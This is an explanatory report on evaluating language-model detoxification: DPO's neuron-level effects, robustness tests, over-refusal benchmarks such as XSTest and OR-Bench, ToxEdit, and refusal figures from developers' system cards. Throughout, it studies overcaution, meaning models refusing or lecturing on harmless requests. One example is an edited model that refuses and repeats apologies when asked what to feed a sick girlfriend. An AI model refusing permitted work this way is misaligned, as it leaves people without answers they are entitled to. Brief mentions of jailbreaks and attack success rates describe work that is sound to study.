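The 256 most toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, but only about 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. Lee and colleagues' explanation is therefore incomplete even for GPT-2, the model they studied, and covers very little of the effect in these larger models.

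The rest of the effect comes from small shifts in neurons throughout the model. If $w$ is the toxicity direction, scaled to length 1, a neuron with activation $m_i$ and vector $v_i$ contributes $m_i\,(v_i\cdot w)$ to toxicity. If the neuron's vector has a component of 0.5 along $w$, lowering its activation from 0.20 to 0.18 reduces its contribution from 0.10 to 0.09. If the component is −0.5, raising the activation from 0.20 to 0.22 lowers the contribution by the same amount, from −0.10 to −0.11. Each change has little effect alone, but they add up because a model has tens or hundreds of thousands of such neurons.

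The table groups neurons by whether their vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether their activation was positive or negative before DPO. Modern activation functions allow small negative values, so even a nearly inactive neuron contributes a little. The four groups contain only neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell, which are 52% to 58% of the total. The other neurons' contributions rose, so DPO's benefit is the difference between two large opposing effects.

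Changing all four groups of neurons reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as much in Llama and Gemma. This supports the claim that the effect is spread widely. It is weaker evidence that the four groups are a real mechanism, because the researchers selected only neurons that had already moved in the helpful direction. They also used a single direction for toxicity. When they tried several directions in GPT-2, many neurons were toxic along one and anti-toxic along another, which made the groups hard to define.

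The study measured text quality in two ways, and either measure alone would have made one of the interventions look free of side effects. The measures were perplexity on Wikipedia text and the overlap between the words in a model's continuation and those in the original article. DPO roughly doubled Llama's perplexity but barely changed its word overlap. Changing the four neuron groups left perplexity the same but reduced word overlap by 5% to 12% across the models.

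The researchers infer that harmful abilities from pretraining are "merely thinly masked" and that small disruptions anywhere in the model could bring them back. This is plausible, but their experiments didn't test it directly. Both studies applied DPO to base models using pairs built from Wikipedia prompts, so these abilities may be harder to restore in a chat model after a developer's full safety training.

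### Testing whether the behaviour returns

A low toxicity score shows that a model suppresses toxic text under the test conditions. If a model produces no toxic text in response to 10,000 randomly chosen prompts, the true rate for prompts of that kind is very probably below 0.03%. This result is only weak evidence of how the model would respond to other kinds of prompts, or how it would behave after further training.

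Users often fine-tune open models for their own tasks, so evaluators need to test separately whether detoxification lasts after fine-tuning. Siu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hawkins and colleagues as evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken toxicity mitigation. A fair test would fine-tune the original and detoxified models on the same harmless data, with several random seeds, and measure the toxicity of both. Without the original model as a control, evaluators could not tell whether a rise in toxicity came from the new data or from the return of suppressed behaviour.

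Tests on unfamiliar inputs should use material that was not used to develop the method, such as longer documents, conversations or other languages, where some edits have already failed. Li and Kasneci similarly tested their correction on three kinds of attack that they had not used to learn it. Averaged over the three target behaviours, the correction raised no attack's success rate by more than 5 points compared with the unsteered model, whether the attack was familiar or new, and it lowered many of the rates. But for corrigibility on Llama, at the strongest setting, it raised the success rate of one familiar attack by 12.5 points. Developers should report such worst cases alongside the averages.

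Knowledge of toxic language inside a model can be useful, since a moderation tool needs it to recognise abuse. For such a tool, a detoxification method that leaves the knowledge in place may be the better choice, provided that it still suppresses toxic output after fine-tuning and on unfamiliar inputs.

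## Refusals of harmless requests and developers' release reports

A detoxification method can reduce toxic output by making a model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. It improves toxicity scores because a polite refusal contains nothing rude. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) notes that a model that refused every prompt would be harmless but useless.

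If a model refuses a share $r$ of all requests, and a share $q$ of its remaining answers is toxic, the share of toxic responses is

$$t = (1-r)\,q$$

A method can therefore lower $t$ without making a single answer less toxic. Suppose that two models each receive 1,000 harmless requests about sensitive subjects:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 20 | 400 |
| Toxic answers | 10 | 10 |
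| Clean answers | 970 | 590 |
| Toxic share of all responses | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Toxic share of answers | 1.0% | 1.7% |

The two models have the same toxicity score, but model B leaves 400 people without an answer and is more often toxic when it does answer. Evaluators need to count refusals of harmless requests to see this difference. They also need to count refusals of harmful requests, because a model that answers everything never refuses a harmless request.

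### XSTest

XSTest measures whether models answer safe questions and refuse unsafe ones. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe questions by hand, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a violent word in a harmless sense, such as killing time at an airport. Others ask about violence in video games, the definition of a crime, historical atrocities or the private details of fictional characters. The researchers then changed as few words as possible to produce 200 unsafe questions. For example, a question about how to kill "a Python process" became one about how to kill "a person".

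XSTest labels every response by hand as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, which combines a refusal with an answer. Any direct attempt to answer counts as compliance, even if the answer is wrong, so XSTest measures whether a model tries to answer but not how good its answers are. Each cell below gives the percentage of full refusals, then of partial refusals. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer puts before the conversation.

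| Model | Safe questions | Unsafe questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38.0 / 21.6 | 99.5 / 0.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14.0 / 15.6 | 97.5 / 2.5 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8 / 0.8 | 23.5 / 12.5 |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 9.6 / 9.2 | 87.5 / 9.0 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4 / 2.0 | 97.5 / 2.0 |

The first version of Llama 2 fully answered just 40% of the safe questions, but a test with only the unsafe ones would have made it look like the best model. Röttger and colleagues think such models react to words like "kill" regardless of the rest of the sentence. Toxicity classifiers make a similar mistake with words like "gay".

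The overall refusal rate is a poor estimate of how often users would be refused, because some question types are much more realistic than others. Of GPT-4's 16 full refusals, 13 were for questions about the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number, which few people would ask. Refusing to explain how to kill a Python process would be a more serious fault in a coding assistant.

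Automatic grading was less accurate than grading by hand. A search for phrases typical of refusals counted GPT-4's answer about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because it began by offering condolences. This method gave GPT-4 a refusal rate of 13.2%, compared with 8.4% by hand. When GPT-4 graded the responses, it missed most partial refusals. Both methods still ranked the five set-ups in the right order on the safe questions.

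### OR-Bench

XSTest soon became too easy. Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, answered nearly all of its safe questions properly. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) therefore automated prompt writing for *OR-Bench*. They had Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, write up to 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories and then turn each prompt into five that sound harmful but aren't.

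Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. If they rejected a prompt, a model without safety training answered it, and the prompt could still enter the benchmark if the three models judged the answer safe. This produced 80,000 safe prompts. The researchers also collected 600 toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything. They detected refusals with a phrase search on the full set and with GPT-4 on the toxic prompts and a hard subset.

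The hard subset contains about 1,000 safe prompts that several of the largest or newest models had refused. Those models were therefore bound to do badly on it, as GPT-2 was on the RealToxicityPrompts challenge subset. Claude 2.1, for example, refused 73% of the full set and 99.8% of the hard subset. The table shows the percentage of the hard subset that an older and a newer model from each developer refused.

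| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 2.1: 99.8 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 43.8 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro: 9.7 | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 88.0 |
| Meta | Llama 2 70B: 96.0 | Llama 3.1 70B: 3.0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023: 57.4 | GPT-4o: 6.7 |

Some of the improvement may come from how the prompts were selected, since a model released after the selection had no part in it. Some prompts may also be mislabeled as safe. Cui and colleagues estimate that at most about 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote are toxic. In a set of 80,000, that could be 1,440 prompts, more than the whole hard subset. Models refuse toxic prompts more often than safe ones, so selecting refused prompts would concentrate these errors in the hard subset unless someone removed them by hand. A refusal rate of a few percent on that subset may therefore be close to ideal.

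Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones was 0.89. Most developers had apparently made their models safer in a way that also made them refuse more safe prompts. The last version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused only 12.7% of the hard safe prompts, but it also refused only 62% of the toxic ones.

Comparing models can't show what caused the difference, since they differ in much more than their safety training. Cui and colleagues ran a separate experiment that changed only the system prompt. When told to be helpful and safe, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35 percentage points more of the toxic prompts, but about 55 points more of the safe ones. The same instruction worked better for Mistral Large, which refused about 20 points more of the toxic prompts and about 10 points more of the safe ones.

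### Checking answers to harmless requests after an edit

Over-refusal can also go unnoticed in a benchmark built for detoxification. SafeEdit tested general ability only with fluency, quiz questions and summaries. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Detoxification*, added a comparison of the model's answers to harmless requests before and after the edit:

$$\mathrm{DL} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\mathrm{Sim}\big(f_{W'}(q),\, f_{W}(q)\big)\right]$$

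Here $f_W(q)$ is the original model's answer to a harmless request $q$, $f_{W'}(q)$ is the edited model's answer, and $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures how similar the two answers are in meaning. DL stands for defence locality, which the paper reports on a scale up to 100. The researchers also began to measure fluency on answers to harmless requests. These are their results for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The first column of figures is an average over four kinds of harmful prompt that were not used in the edit.

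| Version | Safe responses (%) | DL | Fluency | TriviaQA (%) | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.0 | n/a | 7.89 | 64.8 | 25.8 |
| FT-L, fine-tuning of one layer | 90.6 | 64.7 | 6.42 | 63.0 | 25.5 |
| DINM | 99.4 | 3.9 | 1.20 | 63.0 | 25.2 |
| ToxEdit, the paper's method | 98.6 | 95.4 | 8.07 | 62.7 | 26.1 |

When a user asked what to feed a sick girlfriend, the model edited with DINM apologised, refused and then kept repeating the apology. Its low fluency score fits Dong and colleagues' finding that DINM made the output of the same model family highly repetitive. DINM would have looked excellent on the old task benchmarks alone, because it made almost every response safe and lowered the model's TriviaQA score by less than two points.

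The researchers don't explain why the TriviaQA quiz questions didn't reveal this. The two tests may have triggered the edit to different degrees, because the researchers placed a safety instruction before the harmless requests and ran TriviaQA through a separate evaluation program.

DL measures how closely the detoxified model's answers match the original model's, not how often it refuses. A good answer that differs from the original lowers the score, and a method that does nothing gets a perfect one. For example, FT-L scored 95.4 on Mistral 7B, but only 19.8% of its responses were safe, slightly fewer than the original model's. DL is useful only alongside the safety score, and someone still has to read the answers to tell whether a low DL reflects refusal, repetition or harmless rewording.

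ToxEdit avoids most over-refusal by keeping the original weights for harmless requests. A simple classifier reads the model's activations at the end of the prompt, and the model switches to an edited copy of one weight matrix only if the classifier detects a harmful request. Removing the classifier lowered DL from 95.4 to 6.7 but hardly changed safety, so the classifier accounts for nearly all of the reduction in over-refusal.

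The classifier had learned from SafeEdit's training prompts, which probably inflates the result. When the researchers trained it on other data, safety stayed near 100% but DL dropped to about 65, no better than FT-L. They conclude that ToxEdit doesn't depend strongly on its training data. That conclusion is fair for safety but hard to accept for over-refusal, the problem the method was meant to solve.

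SafeEdit's labels are also open to dispute. One question it labels harmful asks for the most groundbreaking adult films, and its example of an unsafe answer is mostly a list of titles with some commentary. The benchmark counts refusing this question as a success, though a film student might consider it over-refusal.

### What developers publish at release

Developers' reports on new models once included toxicity scores. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 produced toxic text on RealToxicityPrompts 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. The report doesn't describe the sampling or the classifier. If these are shares of single continuations, the toxicity probability over 25 draws per prompt would be at most 17% for GPT-4 and 81% for GPT-3.5. The 0.73% figure also doesn't show how often GPT-4 avoided toxic text by declining to continue a prompt.

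In a more useful comparison from the same report, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of OpenAI's exam tests before reinforcement learning from human feedback and 74.0% after. This training taught the model to be helpful as well as safe, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the safety training, and multiple-choice tests can miss losses in written answers. OpenAI also found that the training made the model's confidence a worse guide to whether its answers were correct.

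#### Anthropic's refusal rates

Newer reports concentrate on requests and refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, covers two products that have the same weights but different safeguards. Its table of contents includes tests of harmful requests, bias and capabilities, but no toxicity benchmark. The main refusal tests use single requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas. In each cell, the first figure is for the API (the interface for programmers) without a system prompt, and the second is for the claude.ai app with its system prompt.

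| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests (%) | Refusals of benign requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67 / 99.53 | 0 / 0.34 |
| Opus 5 | 96.34 / 98.54 | 0.09 / 0.47 |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67 / 99.20 | 0.59 / 1.54 |
| Fable 5 | 96.94 / 99.54 | 0.01 / 0.59 |

The system prompt cut Fable 5.1's harmful responses from 5.33% to 0.47% and raised its refusals of benign requests only from 0% to 0.34%. The weights were the same with and without the prompt, so this is good evidence of the prompt's effect. The figures don't measure the effect of the model's safety training, because they all describe the model after that training.

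The benign requests may also be too easy to reveal much over-refusal. Every model answered more than 98% of them, as Llama 3 did on XSTest. Anthropic counts cases where the model "declined to engage", so a response that lectures the user before answering may not count as a refusal. Leaving out partial refusals would have reduced Llama 2's refusal rate on XSTest from 59.6% to 38%.

The score for harmful requests depends on how strict the grader is. Anthropic calls its grading deliberately conservative but does not name the grader alongside these results. In one case, the model declined to give a dose for injecting a drug but explained how to inject it more safely, and the response still counted against the model. Some health workers would prefer that answer to a plain refusal.

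Tests with single requests can also overstate how safely a model behaves. On suicide and self-harm, 99.3% of Fable 5.1's responses to single requests through the API were harmless, but the model behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of longer conversations (±14 points). The app's system prompt raised this to 94%.

#### Safeguards outside the model

The finished product can block harmless requests even when these tables show an over-refusal rate of 0% for the model, because Anthropic ran the tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, such as real-time classifiers. Anthropic also warns that the cybersecurity classifiers on Fable 5.1 will block some benign requests.

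Fable and Mythos share their weights, so the difference between their scores measures how much such safeguards reduce task performance. According to the blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, Anthropic's own results show that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cybersecurity safeguards interfered with unrelated tasks. The safeguards did not reduce the model's underlying ability, but they kept some users from making full use of it.

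This complicates tests by outsiders, as the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes for the earlier Fable 5. In Anthropic's apps, an older model answered any prompt that the safeguards flagged, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had done each task. Through the API, the same prompt produced a refusal. Evaluators could count the task as a failure or send it to the older model, but the two choices measure different things.

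#### Other developers

OpenAI groups part of its testing under "safe completions", its term for answers that help as far as its policy allows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on challenging prompts and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. Neither toxicity nor over-refusal appears in its headings on model safety. Safe completions make refusals harder to count, because many responses are neither full answers nor refusals. Cui and colleagues also call the choice between answering and refusing a false one and want finer categories.

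Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro (2025) gave changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of rates for both unsafe answers and "unjustified refusals". Such figures show the direction of a change but not the resulting rate, since a ten-point drop could be from 12% to 2% or from 60% to 50%.

Open-weight developers have taken different positions on refusals. After Röttger and colleagues shared their results with Mistral, the company added a release note saying that its 7B chat model was intentionally unmoderated, and offered a safety prompt as an alternative. Meta reported that Llama 3 refused fewer harmless requests than its predecessors, and OR-Bench confirmed this. Meta had by then replaced XSTest with private test data.

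### Why the effect of one method is hard to isolate

A release report can be good evidence about a finished system, but it seldom shows what one safety method did, because developers change many things at once. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the share of harmless responses through the API fell by 2.3 points, and scores on most capability tests rose. Either change could come from new training data, a different training process or the safety training itself.

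Better capability scores don't rule out a safety tax either. Suppose a new model would have gained eight points on a benchmark, but safety training lowered its score by three. The report would show a gain of five, and readers would have no reason to suspect a loss. Finding the loss would require testing the same model with and without safety training. During training, Anthropic makes "helpful-only" versions without safeguards, which are close to what this test needs, but its capability summary compares the finished models with their predecessors.

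The tests also change. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced its test of influence operations and began to count partial help as harmful. For Opus 5, it had already introduced a new set of election conversations. It attributes changes in older models' scores to "routine evaluation updates". Scores from different cards are therefore not comparable. HELM's ranking similarly shifted when researchers rescored its models. Anthropic includes older models in each new table, so models can still be compared within one card.

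OpenAI's reports have changed quickly too. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, includes a benchmark called MentalHealthBench that the September card does not have. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November, less than eleven weeks after the card for GPT-6 Astra.

A model can change while outsiders are testing it. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, compared several versions of the same model with different safeguards for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). An early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening when the external classifiers were off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the product would have missed the weakness. Comparing versions in this way could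 also separate the effects of different toxicity safeguards, if the test included harmless requests as well.

Private test sets make all of this harder to check. Anthropic describes its harmful and benign requests without explaining why it keeps them private. One plausible reason is that models could learn published prompts during training and score well without behaving better in general. Regular updates are an alternative to secrecy, and Cui and colleagues designed OR-Bench to be updated regularly to prevent this kind of overfitting.

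Public tests let outsiders check a developer's claims and compare its models with others. Anthropic reported that Claude 3 refused fewer harmless requests than earlier models. On OR-Bench's hard subset, Claude 3 Opus refused fewer prompts than Claude 2.1, but it still refused 91.0% of them, compared with 6.7% for GPT-4o. Public tests can also prompt developers to change their products. After Röttger and colleagues published an early version of their XSTest results and others made similar complaints, Meta removed Llama 2's default system prompt. The model then fully answered about 70% of XSTest's safe questions, up from 40%.
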